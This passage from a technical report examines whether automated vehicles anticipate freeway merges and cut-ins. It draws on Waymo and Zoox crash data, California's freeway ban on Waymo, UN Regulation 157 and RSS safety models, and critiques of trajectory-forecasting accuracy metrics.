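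Teoh and colleagues also compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas. The table gives crashes per million miles. The two rear-end rows cover only crashes between two vehicles.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 77% lower |
| Hits the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
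| Another vehicle hits it from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |

The low sideswipe rate is encouraging for lane changes, but Waymo ran no driverless cars on freeways during the study period. To make the comparison fair, Teoh and colleagues removed the 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes that happened on interstates and other freeways.

Waymo's advantage is smallest when another driver hits its car from behind, and with only 13 such crashes, the data are compatible with no difference. Unnecessary braking by the robotaxi could explain part of this, as could inattentive drivers, who will hit a stationary car regardless of its software.

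Sorting crashes by which vehicle hit the other can't show whether a forecast was wrong. In the 2022 Cruise crash, the other driver hit the Cruise vehicle, and the same is likely when a false merge alarm or a wrong forecast that another driver will yield leads to a crash.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) covers a later period, from August 2025 to March 2026. The article sorts 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag:

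- In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymo was at a stop sign or traffic light in 24 of these, moving in 13, and yielding to someone in six.
- In 12, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from some other direction.
- In 12, another road user hit a moving Waymo, for example by turning left across its path.
- In two, nobody hit the Waymo.
- In four, the fault was mixed or unclear.

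None of these groups is limited to merges or cut-ins. The 13 rear-end crashes into a moving Waymo could include some, since a driver who merges too close behind a car may hit it.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported five injury crashes in the same period, three of which resemble errors at a ramp. In Santa Monica, a Zoox was moving into the lane to its right when an SUV in that lane hit it. The crash report doesn't make clear whether the Zoox had cut in. In San Francisco, an SUV pulled into the parking lane, then came back, as a driver might from an exit lane, and collided side to side with a Zoox. A third Zoox braked in a left-turn lane because an oncoming car "accelerated abruptly", and another vehicle hit it from behind. Either a wrong forecast or a sound one that left too little time to act could have contributed to each crash.

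The most serious ramp crash in the article began with a routing error, not a wrong prediction about another driver. In October 2025, the error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 m beyond an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles joined the freeway and got around it. After more than two minutes, an SUV joined, tried to pass the Waymo and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 m) to the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain.

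No other vehicle touched the Waymo, but its position helped cause the crash. A car leaving the ramp at 20 m/s would reach a stationary vehicle 30 m away in 1.5 seconds, and would have to brake at 6.7 m/s² to stop in time. The SUV's driver had much less space than in a normal merge to find a gap in the next lane. An automated vehicle can therefore create a merging conflict for other drivers even if it predicts all their movements correctly.

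### Freeway service since November 2026

Waymo had carried passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It paused this service in May 2026 after several of its cars drove into freeway sections closed for construction (Holt, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). The company recalled and updated its software to handle closures better. At the end of July, it was preparing to return to Bay Area freeways (Barmann, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, 2026).

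The update didn't solve the problem. Potter describes two later incidents in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a *traffic break*, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back. One officer swerved in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

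California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction applies to Waymo's commercial and driverless-testing permits (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway service in its other markets too (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026), but continued to test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

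The DMV did not cite merging among its reasons. The traffic break did involve other drivers' intentions, since the officers meant to hold traffic back and the Waymo tried to pass them. Potter's account doesn't establish whether the software failed to recognise what the patrol cars were doing or recognised it and tried to pass anyway.

Before it lifts the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. As of 18 November, it had not said when it would decide. The company can't add to its record of driverless merges in ordinary freeway traffic until driverless service resumes.

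### What crash reports leave out

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving driverless cars or driver-assistance systems. A report includes a short narrative, but Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the narratives they read, and some companies had blacked out the whole text. According to Understanding AI, Tesla withholds almost all the important information, including the description of what happened. China publishes no crash data for its robotaxis.

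Even a complete narrative describes only how the vehicles moved. To identify a prediction error, an investigator would need the probabilities the software gave to each possible manoeuvre in the seconds before the crash, and the plan it chose in response. Cruise disclosed its software's prediction in the 2022 case after several meetings with NHTSA, which suggested that the company file a recall report to inform the public.

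Near misses rarely become public, because the order covers only crashes. If a robotaxi fails to predict a merge, brakes at 7 m/s² and stops just short of the other car, the operator doesn't have to report it. NHTSA obtained records of Cruise's thousands of hard-braking events only by opening an investigation. For every crash NHTSA attributed to Cruise's braking, hundreds of these events ended without one, and researchers could learn much more about the forecaster from those.

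Minor contacts are also becoming harder to find, because NHTSA raised the amount of damage that makes a crash reportable in June 2025. Teoh and colleagues examined 134 sideswipes between vehicles going the same way and judged 119 of them too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. A wrong prediction about which car will go first is likely to end in this kind of contact, so the new threshold may leave many of the most relevant cases unreported.

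Mileage data are also limited. US companies don't have to publish how far their cars drive, and only Waymo released figures complete enough for Teoh and colleagues to use. Those figures don't count merges, exits or lane changes. Companies can count individual manoeuvres, as Cruise did with left turns. A similar count of freeway merges, including how many needed hard braking, would allow a direct estimate of the risk per merge.

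Without such counts, detecting an improvement would take a great deal of driving. Scanlon and colleagues calculate that showing a 25% lower rate of police-reported freeway crashes would take 21 to 75 million miles, depending on the area. Rarer crashes require proportionally more miles. Lateral crashes make up 20–35% of the total, so showing the same improvement for them alone would take very roughly 60 to 375 million miles. A 75% improvement would take only about 5 to 33 million miles. Waymo's cars were driving almost 15 million miles a month in late 2025, according to Understanding AI, but that figure includes city streets as well as freeways.

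## How much anticipation do regulations and safety models demand?

The most precise international rule on cut-ins requires an automated car to react quickly, but not to predict that another car will merge. Other rules call for anticipation but mostly don't quantify it, so approval authorities have to judge whether a system anticipates well enough.

### The cut-in rule

The precise rule is in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. Once the driver switches such a system on, it steers, accelerates and brakes on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version allowed up to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h if the system can also change lanes to reach a safe stopping place. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page that tracks changes to the regulation,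 summarises four later supplements without mentioning the cut-in rule.

The system must avoid a collision with a car that cuts in if three conditions hold:

1. The other car is slower and keeps a constant forward speed.
2. Its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it intrudes into the lane.
3. At the moment of intrusion, the time to collision is greater than *v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s, where *v* is the closing speed.

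Intrusion begins when the outside of the car's front tyre nearer the lane marking is 0.3 m past the marking's outer edge. The first term of the formula is the braking reserve from the earlier latest-start formula, with deceleration set to 6 m/s². The second term adds 0.35 seconds for delay.

Suppose a car intrudes 20 m ahead of the ego vehicle and is 8 m/s slower, as in the earlier missed-merge example. The time to collision is 2.5 seconds, which is above the 1.02-second threshold, so the system must avoid the collision. The table shows how the threshold changes with closing speed.

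| Closing speed | Threshold | Gap above which the system must avoid a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 0.68 s | 2.7 m |
| 8 m/s | 1.02 s | 8.1 m |
| 12 m/s | 1.35 s | 16.2 m |
| 16 m/s | 1.68 s | 26.9 m |

The rule requires the system to avoid contact but doesn't set a time by which it must start braking. In the 20 m example, a system that brakes at 6 m/s² could wait 1.8 seconds after the intrusion, until the gap had shrunk to 5.3 m, and still comply.

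The moment of intrusion also comes late in a merge. In the earlier example, the side of the car drifting at 0.5 m/s reaches the line after 1.9 seconds, but the car counts as intruding only after about 2.5 seconds, if we ignore the width of the marking. A system could disregard the indicator, the end of the acceleration lane and the first two seconds of drift, and still meet the numerical requirement.

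The visibility condition mainly excuses the system when something hides the other car, because a car starting from the centre of its lane would have to average more than 1.7 m/s sideways to intrude within 0.72 seconds. It could also excuse the system in some contested merges, where a car runs along the line before moving over. For example, a car that starts 0.2 m short of the line and moves sideways at 0.8 m/s intrudes after 0.63 seconds.

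The constant-speed condition excludes a driver who brakes while cutting across to an exit. When any of the three conditions is not met, the system must still act to reduce the risk, and it may not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy.

### Where the regulation asks for anticipation

A separate paragraph of Regulation No. 157 requires "anticipatory behaviour" towards other road users and gives cutting-in vehicles as an example. It doesn't specify how early the system must respond or which cues it must use.

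The track tests vary the gap, the closing speed and the sideways speed of a cut-in, and include cars that speed up or slow down. They also check for one kind of false alarm, hard braking for a harmless object such as a manhole cover. No listed test has a car drift towards the ego vehicle's lane and then turn back, although the authority may add its own tests. Road tests must include challenging situations, and the regulation lists merging as one of them.

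The rules are more specific when the automated car itself changes lanes. It must then assess whether another vehicle might move into the same space, using cues such as that vehicle's indicator, its motion and the surrounding traffic. The rules therefore require the car to predict intent, but they set no minimum accuracy.

The regulation also limits how much a lane-changing car may rely on the driver behind to yield. In an ordinary lane change, the automated car may not force an approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3 m/s², and the gap between them must never be shorter than the distance the automated car travels in one second. The calculation assumes that the other driver starts braking 0.4 seconds after the automated car begins to cross the line, or 1.4 seconds if its sensors had not tracked the approaching vehicle for a full second beforehand.

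If the automated car is travelling at 25 m/s and the lag vehicle at 30 m/s, the gap shrinks by 2 m before the lag driver brakes and by another 4.2 m during braking. Because 25 m must remain, the automated car needs a lag gap of about 31 m, or 36 m with the longer delay. The human driver in the earlier gap-acceptance example, who merged at the same speeds with 25 m behind, would break this rule.

### Two model drivers

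Regulation No. 157 treats a collision as preventable if a "competent and careful human driver" could have avoided it. Its guidance includes two models of such a driver, which behave very differently in a slow merge.

The first model reacts in steps:

1. It notices a possible cut-in when the other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk.
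3. It takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
4. It reaches its full braking of 0.774 *g* (7.6 m/s²) 0.6 seconds later.

It regards the situation as dangerous only when the time to collision is below two seconds.

Some of these values are close to measurements of real drivers. The 0.375 m limit almost matches the normal wandering of about 0.4 m that Jokhio and colleagues measured. The model's total delay of 1.15 seconds is close to the 1.08 seconds that Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues quote for human reactions to a cut-in. These comparisons support only the wandering limit and the delay, and don't show that careful drivers wait for the time to collision to fall below two seconds.

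The second model is a *fuzzy* safety model, which means that it grades danger on a scale from 0 to 1. It first checks whether the other car, at its present sideways speed, would reach the ego vehicle's path before the ego vehicle had passed it. This is a simple forecast. If the answer is yes, the model compares the gap with two distances:

*d*(safe) = 0.75*v* + *v*² / (2 × 4) − *u*² / (2 × 7) + 2

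*d*(unsafe) = 0.75*v* + *v*² / (2 × 6) − *u*² / (2 × 7)

Here *v* is the ego vehicle's speed and *u* is the other car's. The formulas assume the other car might brake at 7 m/s² and the ego vehicle reacts after 0.75 seconds, then brakes comfortably at 4 m/s² or fully at 6 m/s². Between the two distances, the model brakes harder as the gap shrinks, up to 4 m/s². It exceeds 4 m/s² only if a second measure, which assumes the other car holds its speed, also indicates danger.

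With the cars at 30 and 22 m/s, the safe distance is 102 m and the unsafe distance is 63 m. In the 20 m example, the gap is 40 m when the other car starts to drift, so the second model immediately calls for braking at 4 m/s². The first model doesn't call for braking until the gap has shrunk to 16 m, where the time to collision is two seconds. The table compares the two models and gives a range for the first because its 0.4-second evaluation may or may not be over by then.

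| Yardstick | Braking starts | Gap at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical rule, latest start at 6 m/s² | 1.8 s after intrusion | 5.3 m |
| First model | 1.3–1.7 s after intrusion | 7–10 m |
| Second model | 1.7 s before intrusion | 34 m |

All three models avoid the collision, although the first may do so by less than half a metre. The second brakes comfortably and ends up about 25 m behind the merging car.

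The second model would cause false alarms if a developer used it to control a car. Suppose a car 80 m ahead in the next lane is 8 m/s slower and drifts towards the controlled car at 0.17 m/s, which is within normal wandering. If both cars are 5 m long, the model would brake at about 2.5 m/s². Authorities use the model only to judge scenarios in which a car does cut in, so the regulation doesn't measure how often an equally cautious system would brake unnecessarily.

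### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, also works with safe distances, but it adds rules about who is to blame. The minimum safe distance behind another car is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*),

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car, at speed *v*, may accelerate at up to *a* during its response time *ρ* and then brakes at *b* or harder. The front car, at speed *u*, may brake at up to *B*. If these assumptions hold, the rear car can always stop without hitting the front one.

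The formula doesn't set the values of its parameters. For example, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, *a* = 1 m/s², *b* = 5 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s needs a gap of 52 m if the car ahead is travelling at the same speed, and 78 m if the car ahead is travelling at 22 m/s.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) treats two cars as in danger only when they are too close both along the road and sideways. Responsibility depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a car moves over when the gap along the road is already too short, that car is to blame. If it moves over with enough room and the gap shrinks later, the rear car is responsible for keeping its distance.

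Under RSS, the merging driver is to blame in the 20 m example, because 20 m is far below 78 m. Regulation No. 157 nevertheless requires the automated car to avoid the collision. A similar RSS rule requires the car to avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another. But a developer who aimed only to avoid blame could leave out much of the anticipation that would prevent crashes.

RSS is much stricter when the ego vehicle is the one merging. With the same values, moving in at 25 m/s ahead of a lag vehicle at 30 m/s requires 69 m, more than twice the 31 m under Regulation No. 157. This is mostly because RSS allows for the possibility that the merging car brakes at 8 m/s² just after it enters, whereas the regulation's calculation uses the car's actual acceleration or braking.

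### Reasonable assumptions and hazards without a fault

*IEEE 2846*, published in 2022, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a safety model should consider. They include how hard a car ahead might brake, how fast a neighbouring car might move sideways and how long a driver might take to respond. The standard doesn't set values for these assumptions, so two developers can both follow it and still leave very different safety margins beside a ramp.

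When an automated car detects no vehicle behind it in the target lane, Regulation No. 157 requires it to allow for one approaching from just beyond sensor range at 30 km/h over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, an automated car travelling at 100 km/h would need a rear sensor range of about 81 m to change lanes.

*ISO 21448* covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, a topic it calls the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). A separate standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems. A missed merge usually falls under ISO 21448, because the sensors and computer may work as designed while the forecaster is not good enough for the situation.

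Under ISO 21448, developers look for the conditions that trigger such failures, such as a truck that hides the acceleration lane or a driver who merges without signalling. They then reduce the risk from the known cases and search for unknown ones. The standard does not specify how accurate a forecaster must be. Regulation No. 157 requires auditors of a manufacturer's safety work to be competent in ISO 26262 and in an earlier version of ISO 21448.

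### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum approved two sets of general rules for automated driving systems (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicle types before sale under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, which also includes countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

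Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had given an estimate of about a month.

The global regulation doesn't bind manufacturers directly. Each country that has signed the 1998 agreement is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of the regulation, or explain why it can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that China's delegate described a national regulation based on the draft but with more detailed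 provisions.

UN News reports that automated driving must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) examines the January draft of the global regulation, which requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The system must also detect and respond to relevant objects and events, and reduce the severity of a crash it can't avoid. The draft contains no numerical performance thresholds, unlike Regulation No. 157, which includes a figure of 0.35 seconds.

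Instead, the manufacturer must present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It must describe the conditions in which the system will operate, including the behaviour of other traffic, and support its claims with simulation, track tests and road tests. It must also monitor the cars after sale. A convincing safety case for a highway system would presumably have to cover merging traffic, but the manufacturer chooses how to show that its forecasts are adequate, and the authority decides whether to accept the evidence.

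Work on how to apply the rules has begun. In October, the European Commission presented research on indicators for monitoring cars in use, tested on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Both indicators describe the present gap, so they would register a missed merge only once the cars were close.

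Japan has also asked the group to consider specific rules for end-to-end driving models, because their limited transparency is a concern and it is difficult to find the cause of an accident. A safety case for such a model can't include the accuracy of its merge forecasts if the model doesn't output any.

### What a reaction rule excuses

A fixed reaction rule is easier to test than a requirement to anticipate. An authority can measure the gap, the closing speed and the moment of intrusion on a test track, using the same method for every manufacturer. It doesn't need access to the software or a definition of intent, and it can test an end-to-end model in the same way as one with a separate forecaster. A badly designed anticipation requirement could also reward systems that brake whenever a car drifts.

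But the rule can allow collisions that a careful driver would prevent. Suppose a truck cuts in 15 m ahead of the ego vehicle at a closing speed of 12 m/s. The time to collision is 1.25 seconds, below the threshold of 1.35 seconds, so the numerical rule doesn't require the system to avoid the crash.

Two seconds earlier, the truck was 39 m ahead and nearing the end of the acceleration lane with its indicator on. A driver who expected it to merge and slowed gently at 2 m/s² would be closing at 8 m/s, with a gap of 19 m, when the truck intruded. Braking at 1.7 m/s² would then be enough. The numerical rule covers only the last stage of the encounter, and a system that ignores the earlier cues can reach that stage in a position where nobody expects it to avoid a collision.

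The general duty to anticipate could still apply here, because Regulation No. 157 forbids the system from causing any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The guidance also expects automated systems to prevent some collisions that a human could not. For either provision to have any effect, the authority would have to argue that the truck's merge was foreseeable, with no number to cite.

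Evidence from crashes may not help the authority much either. Regulation No. 157 requires a data recorder that logs events such as the start of an emergency manoeuvre, timestamped to within one second, but the recorder doesn't have to store what the system predicted about the other vehicle.

Authorities could test anticipation without inspecting the system's forecast. They could run the same late cut-in twice, once with the other car indicating and its lane visibly ending and once with neither cue, and check whether the ego vehicle slows earlier in the first run. A third run, in which the other car signals but stays in its lane, would show how hard the system brakes for a merge that doesn't happen.

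## Do the usual accuracy scores measure danger?

Only loosely. Most studies of trajectory forecasting grade a model by its *displacement error*, the distance between where it predicted a vehicle would be and where the vehicle went. The average displacement error (ADE) over a forecast of *T* time steps is

ADE = (1/*T*) Σₜ ‖*ŷₜ* − *yₜ*‖,

where *ŷₜ* is the predicted position at step *t* and *yₜ* is the actual one. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step alone. Both scores count a metre along the lane the same as a metre across it.

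### Equal errors, unequal danger

In the earlier missed-merge example, a car enters the ego vehicle's lane 20 m ahead and 8 m/s slower. Suppose two forecasters each misplace the car by 3 m. The first predicts the merge but places the car too far ahead, so the planner calculates braking of 1.4 m/s² instead of the required 1.6 m/s². The second gets the distance along the road right but places the car too far to the side, still on the acceleration lane. The planner doesn't brake for it, and without a correction the cars collide after 2.5 seconds.

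When error is averaged over time, a forecast that misses a merge can score better than one that predicts it. Suppose a car stays in its lane for the first two seconds of a five-second forecast, then moves sideways at 1 m/s. A forecast that it stays in lane has no error for the first two seconds and is 3 m off at the end, for an average error of 0.9 m. A forecast that gets the merge right but the car's forward speed wrong by 1 m/s is 5 m off at the end, for an average error of 2.5 m.

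In *LMR* (2023), Schmidt, Monninger and colleagues propose measuring error along the lanes instead, so that a forecast in the wrong lane counts as a miss. Three leading forecasters ranked in the same order on this score as on the ordinary scores. Displacement error may therefore rank models sensibly without showing which of a model's errors are dangerous.

The usual score for forecasters that predict several possible paths is minADE, the average error of the closest path. It doesn't depend on the probability the forecaster gave that path. If a car merges, a forecaster that gave the merge a 2% probability gets the same score as one that predicted the same path at 60%, although a planner would probably ignore the 2% forecast. A variant called brier-minFDE adds (1 − *p*)² to the error at the end of the closest path, where *p* is that path's probability. This penalty can't exceed one metre, and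 the 2% forecast scores only 0.8 m worse than the 60% one.

*How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) averages the error over 20 sampled paths instead, because nobody can tell which path is best until the car has moved. But this average can give the same score to a forecast that includes the right path and one that doesn't. Suppose a car is equally likely to merge or stay, and the lane centers are 3.66 m apart. A forecast with one path in each lane has an average final error of 1.83 m whatever the car does, and so does a single path along the line between the lanes, which is wrong in both cases.

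### A safety score and a comfort score

An early and influential criticism of these scores came from Shridhar, Ma and colleagues at Uber's self-driving unit. *Beelines* (2020) compares two errors of the same size: predicting that a vehicle will enter the ego vehicle's path when it stays out, and predicting that it will stay out when it enters. Only the second is likely to cause a crash with that vehicle.

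They proposed one score for each error. The safety score is related to *recall*, the share of the space vehicles really occupied that the forecast covered. The comfort score is related to *precision*, the share of the predicted space that vehicles really occupied. To calculate them, the researchers lay out many simple paths the ego vehicle could take, each with a fixed heading and acceleration relative to the road, and check every position along them:

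safety risk = Σ *w e o u* / Σ *w e*

comfort loss = Σ *w e* (1 − *o*)(1 − *u*) / Σ *w e* (1 − *o*)

*w* is the probability that the ego vehicle reaches the position, *e* is the probability that no real object blocks the way to it, and *o* is the probability that a real object occupies it. *u* is the probability that the position is unprotected, meaning that the forecast puts nothing there or earlier on the path that would make the ego vehicle stop. Lower is better for both scores.

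Suppose the ego vehicle has one path with three equally likely positions, and a car merges into the second. The ego vehicle can't reach the third position, which is beyond that car, so it isn't counted. If the forecaster predicted no merge, one of the two reachable positions is occupied and the forecast failed to rule it out, so the safety risk is 0.5. If the forecaster instead predicted a merge into the second position and the car entered at the third, the safety risk is zero. But the forecast needlessly ruled out one of the two free positions, so the comfort loss is 0.5.

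Shridhar and colleagues tested the safety score on 99 difficult recorded scenes, using a forecaster they had deliberately weakened by shortening its predictions. In simulation, 18 scenes ended unsafely, and human labellers had marked 27 road users in those scenes as important. Four of the ten road users with the worst safety scores were among those 27, a considerably better hit rate than with displacement error. One pedestrian stepped off the pavement into the street, a short distance from the predicted position. Among pedestrians and cyclists, this case ranked 9th by safety score and 120th by displacement error. A cyclist who rode harmlessly off the road ranked 108th by safety score and 3rd by displacement error.

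The method would need changes for a highway ramp. The test covered 30 m of road ahead, which a car at 108 km/h crosses in one second. The calculation also treats the half-metre cells of road as independent of one another. If a car with a 10% chance of merging would occupy 20 cells of the ego vehicle's path, the formula gives an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one is occupied. The score would therefore treat a merge forecast at 10% as almost fully accounted for.

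### When the ego vehicle changes the scene

*Beelines* still scores forecasts against a fixed recording. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Tran, Wu and colleagues tested whether a lower error on recordings leads to better driving. They paired eight forecasters with two planners in SUMMIT, a simulator of crowded city traffic. The simpler planner, RVO, treats each forecast as certain, while DESPOT allows for uncertainty and for other road users' reactions. Both controlled only the ego vehicle's speed. They tested each forecaster in 50 scenarios per experiment, with a driving score that combined speed, smoothness and how often the ego vehicle came within 1 m of another road user.

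The forecasters' error on recordings had no significant link with their driving scores. With DESPOT, forecasters with larger errors tended to have better driving scores, though this could be chance. Tran and colleagues then measured each forecaster's error during its own simulated drives. On this measure, forecasters with smaller errors had better driving scores, as expected.

They attribute the difference to the *dynamics gap*. A forecast changes what the ego vehicle does, which changes what other drivers do. Suppose a forecaster predicts a merge and the ego vehicle slows down. The driver on the ramp sees space open and merges, so the forecast comes true. In the recording, that space never opened, so the same forecast counts as an error.

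Tran and colleagues attribute 77% of the mismatch with RVO and 70% with DESPOT to this gap. Their figures imply that the correlation between error and driving score went from about 0 to −0.77 with RVO and from +0.65 to −0.51 with DESPOT, where −1 would be a perfect match. If each forecaster counts as one data point, −0.51 is too weak to rule out chance. The percentages also overlap with other causes. Switching to the best-of-several score removed 70% of the mismatch with RVO, so the two shares total more than 100%.

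Computing time also affected the driving score. With the simulator running in real time, a constant-velocity forecast that took one millisecond scored 0.753, and HiVT, a learned network that took 24 milliseconds, scored 0.616. When the simulator ran 30 times slower, the scores were almost equal (0.761 and 0.753).

*Closing the Loop* found a similar mismatch in 50 interactive scenes. A version of the forecaster MTR with 86% fewer parameters had a slightly larger error than the full version (0.64 m against 0.60 m). With a planner that prepares for several predicted paths, the smaller version led to collisions in one scene (2%), compared with four (8%) for the full version. Such a small difference is weak evidence that the smaller model is safer. Very low accuracy did hurt driving, since simple formulas that ignored the road had the worst overall driving score with that planner.

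*Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, of three learned forecasters in 9,059 scenes. Lower displacement error correlated with slightly worse driving (−0.34 to −0.40). The paper proposes a score that rewards accuracy in simple scenes and a wide spread of predicted paths in critical ones. This score correlated positively but weakly with driving performance (0.18 to 0.27). The paper gives highways as an example of a simple scene, which suits steady traffic between junctions. At a ramp, however, the scene would have to be classified as critical before the score gave any credit for predicting a possible merge.

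### Evidence from planned paths

Two studies from 2026 found the same weakness in using displacement error to score the path a driving model plans for its own vehicle. They don't test forecasts of other vehicles, so their findings apply to ramps only indirectly.

*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared planned paths with those of expert drivers in 151 unusual and difficult scenes. Human labellers judged whether each planned path posed a threat that the expert's path did not.

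| Planner | Average displacement error | Paths with no added threat |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 35% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 47% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 49% |

The planner closest to the experts added threats most often. For a single planner, though, paths farther from the expert's were more often threatening, and displacement error over five seconds tracked the threats better than error over three. The link was weaker when Sun and colleagues compared different planners.

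The labels record people's judgements rather than actual crashes, and the labellers were told to be conservative and include possible future risks. Three of the researchers labelled Poutine's paths fairly consistently, agreeing on about 79% of cases, but labellers from outside the project were less consistent. The three planners' errors also differ by only 18 cm, so ranking them by displacement means little. The result is evidence that planners with similar errors can differ in how dangerous they are, but it is weaker evidence that a smaller error means more danger.

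Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, studied a driving model called VaVAM in simulation. Its plans were closer to the human driver's path in episodes that ended in a collision (median distance 1.2 m) than in completed episodes (2.0 m). A collision may cut an episode short and leave the car less time to drift from the human path, which could explain part of the difference.

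Their second result avoids that problem. They smoothed each plan while keeping its end point fixed, which changed its average distance from the human path by about 3 cm. VaVAM's driving score rose from 23.1 to 39.6. For another model, UniAD, the smoothing moved plans slightly farther from the human path, but its score still rose from 27.8 to 37.3. Many of the original plans had jerks or turns that the car couldn't follow well, and these barely affect displacement error.

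A score computed from a fixed recording can still be useful. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared results for eight driving methods on two benchmarks. A score that combined safety checks with progress along the route had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving quality in simulation. The correlation for displacement error was −0.36, which is in the expected direction, but eight methods are too few to show that the link is real.

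### Three proposed replacements

**Collision miss rate.** Wang and colleagues, who tested forecasters in near-collisions, count how often a forecaster fails to predict a collision that happened:

collision miss rate = collisions that none of the *k* predicted paths contains / all collisions.

MTR missed 10% of collisions when any of its six predicted paths could contain the collision (*k* = 6) and 24% when only the most probable path counted (*k* = 1). For a variant called MTR-e2e, the rates were 20% and 69%, so in about half of all the collisions, one of its six paths contained the crash but the model gave another path a higher probability, which a best-of-six score doesn't show.

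The measure requires recorded collisions, which are rare. Wang and colleagues used a driving simulator in which computer-controlled cars cut in, merged or braked in front of volunteers. The models predicted the volunteers' reactions, so at a ramp this tests how well a model predicts the lag driver more than how well it predicts the merge. A model could also get a perfect score by predicting a collision every time, which a matching false-alarm rate would reveal. The researchers' model, for example, gave an average collision probability of 79% when there was a collision and 28% when there wasn't.

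**Control-weighted error.** McAllister and colleagues measure how much a wrong forecast changes the planner's output:

control error = ‖π(*y*) − π(*ŷ*)‖,

where π(*y*) is what the planner would do if it knew the true future and π(*ŷ*) is what it does with the forecast. If the true future calls for braking at 1.6 m/s² and the forecast calls for none, the error is 1.6 m/s². If the merging car is so far ahead that the planner does nothing either way, the error is zero.

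They used the same idea in training, giving more weight to road users whose predicted paths could change the ego vehicle's controls the most. In 100 simulated drives past pedestrians, collisions fell from 11 to 1, while displacement error rose slightly, from 2.09 to 2.14 m. But when they trained a forecaster to minimise control error directly, it had 14 collisions. Control error also did not reliably indicate which models were safer, since a model with 4 collisions had a slightly higher control error than the one with 11.

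One reason may be that the formula treats too much braking and too little as equally bad. Keeping the sign of the difference would distinguish them. A more serious problem is that the result depends on one planner. If that planner ignores merging cars, every missed merge gets an error of zero. McAllister and colleagues consider this dependence an advantage, because a developer wants the forecaster that works best with the planner in its own car. But for a regulator comparing companies, the fixed ego paths in *Beelines* are a better basis.

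**Closed-loop collision rate.** The most direct measure is the share of simulated drives that end in a collision:

collision rate = drives with a collision / all drives.

The danger also depends on the planner. In *Closing the Loop*, one planner had collisions in 12% of scenes and the other in 2%, even with a perfect forecast of the surrounding traffic. Comparing forecasters with the same planner removes part of this problem, but the best forecaster for one planner may not be the best for another.

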